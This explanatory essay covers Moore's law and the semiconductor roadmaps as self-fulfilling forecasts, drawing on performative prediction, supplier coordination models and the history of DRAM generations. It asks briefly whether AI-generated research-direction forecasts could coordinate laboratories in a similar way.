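# Moore's law and semiconductor roadmaps as self-fulfilling forecasts, and what they imply for AI-chosen research directions

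## What are Moore's law, the chip roadmaps and self-fulfilling forecasts?

Moore's law is the expectation that the number of components on a computer chip will double about every two years. It began as a 1965 forecast by Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel. From 1992 to 2016, the chip industry also published technology roadmaps. These were based on the assumption that progress would continue at roughly Moore's pace, and they listed what engineers would have to develop, and by when, to maintain it.

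Moore's law was an unusual prediction because the chipmakers and suppliers who planned by it and by the roadmaps also did the work that would decide whether it came true. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, Moore said that "in one respect it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to keep pace with it to remain competitive.

### Chips, components and nodes

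A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries a whole electronic circuit. The circuit's components are mostly transistors (tiny switches), along with parts such as resistors. Manufacturers build many copies of the circuit side by side on a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, and then cut the wafer into pieces called dice. Some dice fail, often because a defect has landed on a part that matters. The share that works is called the yield, and much of the economics of chips depends on it.

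A technology node is one generation of chip manufacturing, named after a feature size such as 250 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition* (ITRS, 2003) defined that size as the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one metal line to the next, in whichever product packed its lines most tightly. In 2003 that product was DRAM, the working memory of computers. Lengths traditionally shrank to about 0.7 of their former value from one full node to the next. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly a half, the same circuit then took up about half the area, and twice as many components fit in the same space. The roadmap scheduled the 90-nanometre node for 2004, then 65 for 2007, 45 for 2010, 32 for 2013 and 22 for 2016.

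The names companies gave their processes had already drifted away from the measured half-pitch by then, and they drifted further. EDACafe (2020), summarising a later roadmap's complaints, describes how the node name became a marketing label. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that in the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates stays at 42 nanometres from the "A10" node through to "A5", although those names suggest 1 nanometre and half a nanometre.

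Moving to a new node takes much more than one better machine. To print one layer of a circuit, a manufacturer coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive film. An exposure tool projects a pattern onto the film from a mask, a plate that carries the design. Chemicals wash away part of the resist, and other machines then remove or add material where the wafer is bare. The manufacturer repeats this for every layer. The 90-nanometre generation had seven layers of metal wiring alone (Moore, 2006, *Moore's Law at 40*).

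Shrinking a chip's features requires changes to nearly every manufacturing step. Finer patterns eventually require light of a shorter wavelength, which needs its own resists, masks and optics. At 13 nanometres, the wavelength the industry was then preparing to use, no material is fully transparent, so the exposure tool has to use mirrors instead of lenses. Thinner insulating layers leak current, so chemists have to find new materials. Measuring instruments must resolve smaller flaws, test equipment must check more circuitry, and the package (the housing that connects a chip to the outside world) must meet the new chip's requirements.

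Separate companies make most of these things, and they have to start early. The ITRS experts estimated that production tools typically exist 12 to 24 months before a node enters production, with trial versions earlier still. A resist earns its maker nothing until the light source it was designed for is finished, and the light source is useless without the resist. Economists call such pieces of work complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are done too. Pieces of work are substitutes when each is worth less if others do the same thing, as when two suppliers develop near-identical resists for one customer.

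### Moore's forecast of 1965

The magazine *Electronics* asked Moore for a ten-year outlook on semiconductor components. Integrated circuits were then mainly a military product, and they cost more than the same circuits wired together from individual parts. Many engineers doubted that this would change, partly because they underestimated yields. They argued that if only a fifth of transistors work, a chip with eight of them should work 0.2⁸ of the time, or fewer than three times in a million. That calculation assumes that each transistor fails independently of its neighbours. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reported that yields for ordinary integrated circuits were already comparable to those for single devices.

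His own argument was about cost. Suppose it costs *C* to make and package one die with *n* components, and a share *Y(n)* of such dice work. The cost of each working component is then

*c(n) = C / (n × Y(n))*

The notation paraphrases Moore's prose, which describes two opposing effects. While *n* is small, adding components barely affects the yield, so the cost per component falls almost in proportion to 1/*n*. As *n* grows, more dice contain a fatal flaw, and once the yield drops faster than *n* rises, the cost per component climbs again. Plotted against *n*, the cost per component is U-shaped, and the lowest point is the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest.

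Better manufacturing moves that minimum to a higher number of components. For instance, if the yield falls as *e*^(−*n*/*N*), where a larger *N* stands for a cleaner process, the cost per component is lowest at *n* = *N*. Doubling *N* therefore doubles that number of components.

Moore put the minimum at about 50 components in 1965 and expected about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. On those figures the cheapest kind of chip would cost about twice as much as before and hold twenty times as much. The number of components at the minimum had been doubling roughly every year, and he supposed that it would go on doing so for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975. (Ten doublings of 64 make 65,536.)

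Moore had little evidence for his forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", and he later told Scientific American that precision had not mattered to his argument that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to make electronics. He also wrote that no law of nature prevented high yields: "Only the engineering effort is needed." Whether the forecast came true therefore depended partly on how much effort people put in.

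In 2024 a company unveiled a chip with 4 trillion transistors, which Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'* compares with the 65,000.

### The revision of 1975, and the "18 months"

The industry kept close to Moore's projection for a decade. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore broke down the causes of the growth. The number of components per chip had doubled every year since 1959, an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness" in circuit and device design, which reduced the space wasted between components.

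Clever design had little more to contribute, because in the charge-coupled device (CCD), a new type of memory chip, the active parts already sat almost as close together as they could. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. After that, he expected the curve to flatten, so that by about 1980 its slope "might approximate a doubling every two years". The pace did slow to that rate, but it did so immediately, as Moore later acknowledged.

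Kanellos (2003), in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, traces the popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, to David House, an Intel executive who was talking about computer performance, not the number of transistors. "House said 18 months, not me," Moore told an audience that year. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the count by about 1,000, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, named the law. As the name spread, people stretched it to cover speed, price and almost anything else that improved exponentially.

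### Roadmaps

A technology roadmap is a published timetable of the capabilities an industry will need, with the technical requirements for each date. It differs from a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, and from a target, which is an aim that somebody adopts and can miss without having been mistaken. A roadmap is closer to a conditional statement of what engineers must be able to do by a given year if the trend is to continue. In practice, the three overlap. The experts behind the ITRS presented its figures as the industry's "best current estimate" of what it would need, but said they had compiled them "in the spirit of a challenge". They coloured a number red when nobody knew how to manufacture what the timetable required. They warned readers that a red number was not a target, but some evidently treated it as one.

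Three roadmaps followed one another, each looking about 15 years ahead:

| Roadmap | Years | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) | 1992 to 1997, in three editions | The US Semiconductor Industry Association |
| International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) | 1998 to 2016 | The industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States |
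| International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) | 2016 onwards | IEEE, the engineers' professional body |

SEMATECH, a research consortium that US chipmakers founded in 1987 and later opened to foreign firms, helped run the first two roadmaps. The IRDS is broader and covers whole computing systems as well as the chips inside them, as IEEE's *What is the IRDS?* explains. It is still active, and IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* lists a 2025 update.

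### Forecasts that change what happens

The idea of a self-fulfilling forecast comes from sociology. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. His example was an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank can repay everybody at once. Merton contrasted this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect the comet's orbit. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, recounts how others have since described much the same idea under other names, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

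Merton could call the belief about his bank "false" because he invented the bank and could stipulate that it was solvent. Nobody can say that Moore's forecast started out false, because nobody knows how fast chips would have improved if he had not published it. For technology, a better definition is that a self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people act on it, and would not have come true, or not as soon, if it had not been published. An accurate forecast is not necessarily self-fulfilling, since it may have come true because the forecaster understood the subject.

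Merton also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", or self-defeating forecast, which people act on in a way that makes it false. The chip roadmaps may contain an example. The 2001 edition of the ITRS warned of a possible "red brick wall" around 2005 or 2006, a set of requirements that no known method could meet. Two years later the ITRS experts reported that continued research had postponed some of those difficulties. The warning was usefully self-defeating if it prompted that research, but merely too pessimistic if engineers would have done the same work anyway.

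An influential forecast changes what happens, whether or not it proves accurate. Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts are both influential, but a forecast can be influential without being either. For example, the 2003 roadmap had a section on experimental devices that might one day replace the ordinary transistor, and its contributors accepted that some of the devices would not work. If a laboratory took up one of those devices because the roadmap listed it, the roadmap changed what that laboratory did, even if the device failed.

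That section also differs from Moore's law in its subject. A pace forecast concerns how fast a known measure, such as components per chip, will improve. A direction forecast concerns which line of research will pay off. Moore made both kinds. His 1965 article forecast that silicon circuits would prevail over rival ways of miniaturising electronics, and that direction forecast has held up very well. Ten years later he expected CCD memories to keep the component count doubling every year for a while longer, but they failed because stray radiation from the packaging could wipe out stored data. The two-year doubling survived that failure because manufacturers could reach the same count by other routes, whereas a bet on CCD memory itself depended on that one technology. The roadmaps could forecast direction too. EDACafe credits the ITRS with foreseeing, as early as 1998, the move to new gate materials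 and to the fin-shaped transistor.

Researchers can now ask AI systems which lines of work look most promising, and the answers are direction forecasts. If many laboratories acted on the same answers, those forecasts might coordinate research much as the roadmaps coordinated chipmaking. It is still unclear whether laboratories would follow the forecasts, and whether research would be better or worse if they did. The history of the chip roadmaps is some of the best evidence on both questions.

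## How can publishing a forecast help make it come true?

The bank in Merton's story failed because depositors reacted to a rumour. An honest forecast can also change what it predicts, because people who read it may act on it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that this made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, showed that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction in advance.

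### Accurate forecasts as fixed points

Both papers treat the outcome as a function of the published forecast. Let *P* be the forecast and *R(P)* the outcome after people read it and act. The forecast is accurate if *R(P) = P*, which makes *P* a fixed point of *R*.

If economists forecast a high crop price, farmers plant more, and the extra supply pushes the price down. If a forecast of *P* leads to a price of 90 − *P*/2, then a forecast of 80 produces a price of 50, and a forecast of 40 produces a price of 70. Both forecasts fail because farmers believe them. A forecast of 60, however, produces a price of 60, because the forecaster has accounted for how farmers will react to it.

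The 1954 papers proved that at least one published forecast will match the resulting outcome if the outcome stays within bounds and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose a published poll affects a candidate's share of the vote. If the poll predicts 0%, her share cannot be lower than the forecast, and if it predicts 100%, her share cannot be higher. If her share changes continuously as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

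Even when an accurate forecast exists, it is hard to find, because the forecaster has to know *R*, which depends on how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that each degree of belief has its own accurate forecast, and that forecasters may never learn which one applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

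Sudden jumps in how people respond to a forecast are also a problem. Suppose engineers relax and finish late whenever a forecast puts the chance of a delay below 50%, but work weekends and finish on time when it is 50% or more. Any single number they are given will then be wrong. But a forecaster who publishes 49% for half of such projects and 51% for the rest is right on average, because half the projects run late. Perdomo proved that randomised forecasts of this general kind work for any response, however abrupt, as long as the outcome stays within bounds. The forecaster can learn from the results of earlier forecasts without knowing *R* beforehand. However, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of results, so halving it takes four times as many. An industry that publishes a roadmap every year or two could not collect enough results, though a hospital that makes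 predictions about thousands of patients could.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo's proof belongs to a branch of machine learning called performative prediction, which studies predictions that influence what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this influence can make a prediction inaccurate or self-fulfilling. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that may look wrong in hindsight because it led officials to contain the disease. A bank that expects a borrower to default, however, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

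The bank comes from the paper that founded the field. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher fits a model with parameters *θ* to data from a fixed distribution *D*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced *D* with *D(θ)*, the distribution that arises once people make decisions using the model. They defined the model's performative risk as its average error on the data that it helps to produce:

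*PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)*

Here *Z* is a single case and *ℓ* measures the model's error on it. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data the forecaster checks them against.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would predict better on the data that this one produced. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, meaning that no other model would predict better when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. A stable model is the modern counterpart of the 1954 fixed point.

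Perdomo and colleagues showed that the two can differ, using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose that the chance of heads is 70% if the forecaster publishes 50%, and that each percentage point added to the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. These figures are one case of their formula:

| Published chance of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
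| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.186 |

The accurate, stable forecast is 75%, but an exaggerated forecast of about 83% has the lowest average error. Exaggerating makes heads more likely, so each toss is easier to predict, and up to a point this gain outweighs the loss of accuracy. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggested that this might help explain human overconfidence, if confidence makes success more likely.

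Forecasters who keep revising their forecasts to match the latest results will move towards the stable forecast. In the coin example, they would publish 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and approach 75%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining converges if the error measure is well behaved and the data are not too sensitive to the model. They also gave conditions under which the stable and optimal models are close. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

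When publishing a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecast can be accurate but nearly useless. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the chance of an event always equals the probability the forecaster publishes. Every forecast is then accurate, but a forecast of 50% leaves the event as uncertain as a coin toss, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would settle it. Perdomo proved more generally that a forecast can pass every reasonable test of accuracy and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

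"Optimal" here means only that the predictions have the smallest errors. People who publish a timetable for chips presumably care more about when the chips arrive than about the accuracy of their forecasts, so they might accept a larger error to get faster progress.

### Influence without accuracy

Suppose that the next generation of chips would take three years if nobody published a forecast. Let *p* be the interval that a forecaster publishes, and let the interval that follows be

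*T = (1 − w) × 3 + w × p* years

The weight *w* measures how strongly the industry responds to the forecast. At *w* = 0 the forecast has no effect, and at *w* = 1 the industry matches it exactly.

With *w* = 0.5 and a forecast of two years, the new generation takes 2.5 years, six months less than without the forecast but six months more than predicted. The forecast therefore influences the outcome but isn't self-fulfilling.

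For any *w* below 1, the only accurate forecast in this model is three years, and publishing it changes nothing. If *w* = 0.5 and the forecaster starts with two years, then revises each edition to match the last result, the next forecasts would be 2.5 years and then 2.75, and the speedup from the first forecast would gradually disappear. To get chips in two years, the forecaster would have to publish one year. Readers might soon stop believing such forecasts, and *w* would fall.

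The weight can also be negative, if people work to prevent what the forecast describes. With *w* = −0.5, if a pessimistic forecast says the next generation will take four years, it arrives in 2.5 years. The "red brick wall" in the 2001 chip roadmap may have had this effect.

### Suppliers who need one another

In that model, the industry's response is a straight line with one fixed point. Complements can create two.

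Suppose a new generation of chips needs five suppliers, who make the light source, the photoresist, the masks, the optics and the measuring instruments. At their normal pace, they will all be ready in three years. Each can be ready in two by spending an extra $10 million. If all five are ready in two years, each earns an extra $25 million. If even one is late, the others have spent the $10 million and earn nothing extra.

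Each supplier hurries if it expects the others to take two years, but not if it expects them to take three. Forecasts of two and three years are therefore both fixed points, meaning that each comes true if every supplier expects the others to meet it. Each supplier is better off by 15 if they all take two years. Even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the technology could not say which forecast will come true without also knowing what the suppliers expect of one another.

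A supplier who is unsure about the others has to work out the odds. Let *q* be the probability it gives to each of the other four hurrying, and assume that their decisions are independent. All four will hurry with probability *q*⁴, so it pays to join them if

*25 × q⁴ > 10*

which requires *q* to be above about 0.80. A supplier that is 70% sure of each of the others can expect to earn only about 6 for its 10, and should wait. With twenty suppliers, the condition becomes 25 × *q*¹⁹ > 10, and *q* must be above about 0.95. Even a supplier that is 90% sure of each of the others should then wait, because the chance that all nineteen will be ready is less than 14%. The more finely an industry divides its work among separate firms, the more confidence each firm needs in the rest.

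In real supply chains, a delay usually does less harm, because a chipmaker may be able to use an older resist for a while or find a second source for a late part. A large customer could also promise to compensate suppliers that hurry if the others are late. But covering twenty suppliers would take many contracts, and publishing a timetable costs much less, although it binds nobody.

Direction forecasts can work the same way. Suppose there are two possible light sources, each needing its own resist, masks and optics. If all the suppliers expect the first to win, they will build for it, and it will win, even if the second would have made better chips. The forecaster would appear to have understood the technology, even though the forecast came true because suppliers acted on it.

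### Why it matters that the forecast is public

Suppose a consultant writes privately to each of the five suppliers, forecasting that the new generation will arrive in two years. A supplier who gets this letter has to guess who else got one. If it is 90% sure that each of the others did, and everyone with a letter hurries, it can expect to earn 25 × 0.9⁴, or about 16, which is more than the cost of 10.

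But the supplier may suspect that the others are only 70% sure who received letters. The others would then have good reason to wait, so the supplier should wait too, no matter how sure it is that they have read the forecast. The same doubt can arise about what the others think everyone else believes. All five could have the letter and find the forecast plausible without any of them acting on it.

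Publishing the forecast in a document that the whole industry reads makes it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

A public forecast can also link the suppliers' decisions. Suppose each supplier sees a 70% chance that the industry will take the forecast seriously, in which case all the others will hurry, and a 30% chance that none of them will hurry. It is still 70% confident in each of the others, as in the case where it should wait. But because the others will now succeed or fail together, it can expect to earn 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 if it hurries, so it should. When decisions are linked this way, any confidence above 40% is enough, whether there are five suppliers or twenty.

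Even so, publishing the forecast does not guarantee the faster outcome. If all five suppliers read it but each expected the others to ignore it, each would be right to wait. The forecast needs a reputation for being followed, which depends partly on its past record and partly on who backs it.

Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. In a group made up only of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct unpublished one is not. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility, whereas in a group with many hermits it is working out what would happen in the first place.

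The five suppliers are trackers because their efforts are complements. Firms whose efforts are substitutes have reason to act more like hermits, since each gains by doing what the others have not done.

### Rivals and requirements

A forecast can affect the outcome by assuring firms that complements will be ready. It can also make firms afraid of falling behind their rivals, an effect that doesn't depend on complements.

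Suppose two competing chipmakers can each spend 10 to bring out their next chip a year early. If only one hurries, it wins business worth 5, and the other loses 15 because it sells less and has to cut its prices. A firm that expects its rival to keep to the normal pace should do the same, since hurrying would cost 10 to gain 5. A firm that expects its rival to hurry should hurry too, since it would spend 10 to avoid losing 15. There are again two fixed points, and a forecast of faster progress could lead both firms to hurry.

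The firms would gain nothing from the race, however, because each would spend 10 and end up level with the other, whereas each of the five suppliers came out ahead by 15. Customers would get better chips sooner, so the race might still be good for society. A firm in such a race need not believe the forecast either, as long as it thinks its rival does. Moore had this channel in mind when he spoke of companies having to keep pace to stay competitive.

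The third way a published forecast can help make itself come true is through organisations turning hopes into plans. This process is a central subject of the sociology of expectations, which studies how shared ideas about the future guide work on new technology. The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), a thesis that helped establish the field, is that "promises are converted into requirements". Van Lente developed the idea further with Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology.

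Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the process as a cycle. It starts with a promise, which may be only a vague picture of what a technology could do. People who take the promise seriously then identify the specific functions the technology would need. Those requirements justify funding and a project, which gives researchers some protection while they work. Their results lead to new promises and requirements, and over several rounds the gap between the promise and the technology may narrow.

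A forecast that chips will have finer features by a certain year might lead a chipmaker to ask its suppliers for a resist that can print them. A resist company then sets up a project with a budget and a deadline. The chemists on that project now have to meet the forecast date or explain why they missed it, and they may keep working towards it even if they privately think it is unrealistic. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) describe something similar in the chip industry, where laboratories made extra efforts when their specifications seemed likely to fall short of Moore's law.

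Requirements can therefore outlast the beliefs that created them, at least until the next budget, but not indefinitely. Borup and Konrad also describe "hype-disappointment cycles", in which expectations build up and then collapse, sometimes suddenly, and lose their power to coordinate people. Expectations may later recover in the same or a different form.

One forecast can work through all three channels at once. A resist maker might hurry because it trusts that the light source will be ready, because a competitor is developing a similar resist, and because its largest customer has written the date into a specification. It is hard to tell afterwards which of these mattered most, but they would fail in different circumstances. If the light source fell badly behind, the resist maker would stop trusting that it would be ready but would still have to worry about its competitor. If the competitor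 then left the business, the resist maker would still have to meet the customer's deadline.

### What a forecast cannot change

All these channels work by changing what people do, so a forecast can only bring about what people are able to do. Suppose the optics supplier cannot be ready in two years, however much it spends. Three years is then the only forecast that can come true. If the other four suppliers believe a two-year forecast anyway, they will waste 40 between them.

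It is often unclear whether a difficulty is a limit of nature or only of the method in use. For instance, no forecast could make a lens work at a wavelength of 13 nanometres, but a forecast that the industry would need that wavelength could give engineers a reason to develop mirrors instead. When Moore argued in 1965 that the industry needed only engineering effort to achieve high yields, he was in effect claiming that his forecast faced no physical limit over the next ten years. Such a claim could not hold forever, because on a chip of fixed size with a single layer of transistors, each doubling halves the space available to each transistor, and a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom.

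## How did Moore's law become a timetable for chipmakers before 1991?

Moore's forecast could only help bring about what it described if chipmakers knew of it and changed their plans as a result. There is little sign that they did in the first ten years. Van Gerven (2023) notes in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that the 1965 article attracted little attention when it came out. The article also cannot have caused the pace that Moore extrapolated, because the number of components had already doubled every year from 1959 to 1964.

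### A forecast that few people followed

In a conversation with Carver Mead that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed, Moore recalled that Fairchild was still developing the last chip in his data, which had about 60 components, when he made the forecast. Some of the forecast's early accuracy therefore came from his knowledge of work in progress, which most of his readers did not have.

The record for the next few years is also patchier than it looks on the usual chart. When Moore updated his chart in 1975, he plotted four chips from the early 1960s, a cluster from the early 1970s, and none from 1965 to 1968. He said in 1979 that he had struggled to find any product from those years that came close to the limit of possible complexity. Factories could make more complicated chips than anyone had a use for. Moore told Mead that a complex chip tended to be so specialised that a computer might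 need only one, and that with manufacturers building about 10,000 computers a year, the cost of designing the chip outweighed everything else.

Moore reasonably left those chips out, because he wanted to track the most complex chips that a factory could make economically. But the chart doesn't show whether the industry as a whole kept up with the line. If chipmakers had treated an annual doubling as a deadline, they would have missed it in the late 1960s.

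Moore's revised forecast of 1975 did not work as a deadline either. It relied on CCD memories, and when these failed, the slowdown he had expected by about 1980 came almost at once. Moore predicted the new growth rate correctly but overestimated the number of components per chip. If manufacturers had been working to his curve, they would have had reason to catch up with it, but they carried on from the lower level.

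In 2005, Moore said he doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast or paid it any attention.

### How several forecasts came to look like one law

People now speak of Moore's law as a single prediction that held for decades. But both the thing that was supposed to grow and the rate of growth changed several times:

| Period | Measure | Expected pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | Doubling every year |
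| 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | Doubling every year, slowing to every two years by about 1980 |
| Early 1980s | Bits on a DRAM chip | Quadrupling every three years |
| 1990s | Often the speed of a processor | Doubling every 18 months |

Moore's reasoning also changed. In 1965 he argued from cost, and assumed that engineers could build whatever was worth building. By 1975 he was adding up technical improvements, such as finer lines and larger chips. Processor speed can also increase without a rise in the number of transistors on a chip, which was Moore's own measure. Intel's 486 processor handled 20 million instructions a second in 1989, and a version with the same number of transistors handled 41 million in 1991.

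Moore was entitled to revise his forecast, and he announced the new rate before the old one had failed. But a forecast that keeps changing is hard to plan by. A supplier who wanted to follow Moore's law in 1976 would have had to decide whether the next doubling was due in one year or two, and on which kind of chip.

Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, did much to make the curve look simpler. In 1977 he wrote about microelectronics for *Science* and *Scientific American*, and reused Moore's 1975 graphs without adding any newer chips. Moore had labelled his main graph as an approximate count for "complex integrated circuits". Noyce's label in *Science* was "circuit complexity versus time of introduction", which a reader could easily take to cover chips in general. Under that label, the gap from 1965 to 1968 looked like part of an unbroken trend. Noyce also popularized the phrase "Moore's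 law", and by 1981 an industry analyst had remarked on how widely people copied his graphs.

According to van Gerven, Mead spread the idea in person, taking Moore's latest plots with him when he visited universities, electronics firms and the military. Mead also showed that transistors would work better as they shrank, when many engineers assumed they would work less well.

It is hard to prove that these efforts changed what companies did, but they made the law known across the industry, which it had not been in 1965. As the earlier example of the five suppliers shows, a forecast can coordinate firms only once each can assume that the others know it.

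By then there was also a steadier trend to point to. An exponential curve fitted to 43 DRAM chips that went into volume production between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s has the number of transistors per square millimetre doubling about every 26 months. The curve accounts for 76% of the variation, so individual chips could still differ noticeably from it. The growth rate usually given with this result, 31% a year, matches 26 months only if the growth compounds continuously. With annual compounding, doubling would take about 31 months.

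*Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) cites a SEMATECH estimate that the area of silicon needed for each bit of DRAM fell by 29% a year, so density doubled about every 24 months. DRAM chips also grew in area by roughly 40% with each generation. Together, these changes put four times as many bits on a chip every three years, a doubling every 18 months. The doubling time for the same chips can therefore be 18, 24 or 26 months, depending on what one measures.

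### The three-year memory chip

Moore's law came closest to being a timetable for DRAM. A DRAM chip consists of one small memory cell repeated thousands of times, so designers could work out a new chip fairly easily and manufacturers could use their most advanced process to make it. Buyers wanted enormous numbers of these chips. Different makers' chips were also close substitutes, so firms competed mainly on price.

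Intel released a DRAM chip with about 1,000 bits (1K) in 1970. The Computer History Museum dates the 4K chip to 1973, the 16K to 1976 and the 64K to 1979. Each generation held four times as many bits as the last and came three years later, so anyone who had watched the first few could guess the next.

The size of each new memory chip was predictable before much else about it was. In *World Top Position in DRAM*, Makimoto, who was at Hitachi and later ran its 64K project, recalls the confusion of the 4K generation. Intel and Motorola sold 4K chips with 22 pins, Texas Instruments sold one with 18, and Mostek one with 16. Hitachi kept changing its plans to follow them and ended up developing six series of 4K products. After the 16-pin design won, engineers from rival firms and their customers began meeting to agree on common specifications for later generations, and Makimoto attended from 1977.

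This suited Japanese companies. They were behind the Americans in the mid-1970s, and it was easier to catch up on a product whose next version they could describe in advance. From 1976 to 1979, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba took part in a joint research programme on chip manufacturing, and the Japanese government paid about 40% of the cost.

Moore thought his curve had helped Japanese chipmakers. He told Scientific American that it was "the best thing I ever did to the Japanese semiconductor industry". Before then, he said, the chip industry had seemed to move in more or less random directions, which did not suit companies that planned from the top down. Once their managers understood how DRAM was progressing, "they could multiply by four as well as any of us".

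Hitachi started its 64K project in July 1978 and announced a working chip in May 1979. Japanese firms mostly improved their existing 16K designs and avoided anything likely to delay production. They also innovated. Hitachi's memory chips, for example, ran on a single 5-volt supply, while earlier ones had needed two or three voltages.

Most of the American firms were more ambitious and tried to get a start on the 256K generation by building some of its new techniques into their 64K chips. These caused unforeseen problems, and Japanese firms reached the market almost two years ahead of most of them. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up, but only by redesigning their chips quickly and at great expense. In July 1981 the research firm Dataquest ranked Hitachi first in 64K chips, with 200,000 in a quarter, followed by Motorola with 125,000 and Fujitsu with 100,000. Japanese companies had 69.5%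 of the market that year, according to figures from *Fortune* that Makimoto quotes. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Japanese High Tech Challenge* reported much the same to American television viewers.

A delay was so costly because the price of a DRAM chip fell quickly once production began. The first firms to sell a new generation had few competitors, so they could expand output and lower their unit costs. A firm that arrived two years later had higher costs and had to sell at the lower price its rivals had already reached.

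In earlier generations, if only a few American firms could make a new chip and most of them ran late, computer makers might have had to wait. By 1980, two countries had capable manufacturers, which used different methods and were unlikely to hit the same problem at once. When manufacturers in one country ran late, those in the other took their customers.

Competition therefore held firms to the three-year cycle, because a firm that moved too slowly or attempted too much at once lost its market. The supply of equipment probably strengthened the pattern. Flamm notes that new lithography tools also arrived about every three years, and that manufacturers typically used them on DRAM first. A chipmaker that wanted to move much faster might not have had the right machines.

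This is good evidence that rivals forced one another to keep pace, but weaker evidence that they did so because of a forecast. Japanese managers could have inferred the fourfold increases from the chips already on sale. Hitachi also had another reason to expand. In 1979 IBM launched a project with Hitachi for a memory module made of two stacked 16K chips, and forecast that it would need 4 million modules in 1981 and 10 million in 1982. Makimoto says those quantities were about ten times what Hitachi was used to.

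The three-year cycle did not come from Moore's papers either. At his 1965 rate, the number of components on a chip would have quadrupled every two years; at the rate he expected from about 1980, it would have quadrupled every four. DRAM makers quadrupled memory every three years, faster than they would have if they had followed Moore's latest published figure. If a forecast was fulfilling itself in the 1980s, it was the industry's own expectation of a chip with four times the memory every three years, which people had attached Moore's name to.

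### What kind of thing is the law?

At one extreme, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that the trend lies in the materials themselves, and that people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian Cyrus Mody describes this position in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*. The trend's existence before 1965 supports this view, as does the steady pace that DRAM makers kept up without anyone officially setting it. The gap in the late 1960s is evidence against it. By Moore's account, the materials and factories were ready, but manufacturers did not build chips near the limit until they had found products that could sell in large numbers.

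Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, has a related explanation that is easier to test. He points to the learning curve, the tendency of unit costs to fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Van Gerven reports that the cost of an electronic switch follows this pattern from vacuum tubes through single transistors to chips. As a formula,

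*c = a × V*^(−*b*)

where *c* is the cost of a switch, *V* is the number made so far, *a* sets the scale and *b* measures how fast manufacturers learn.

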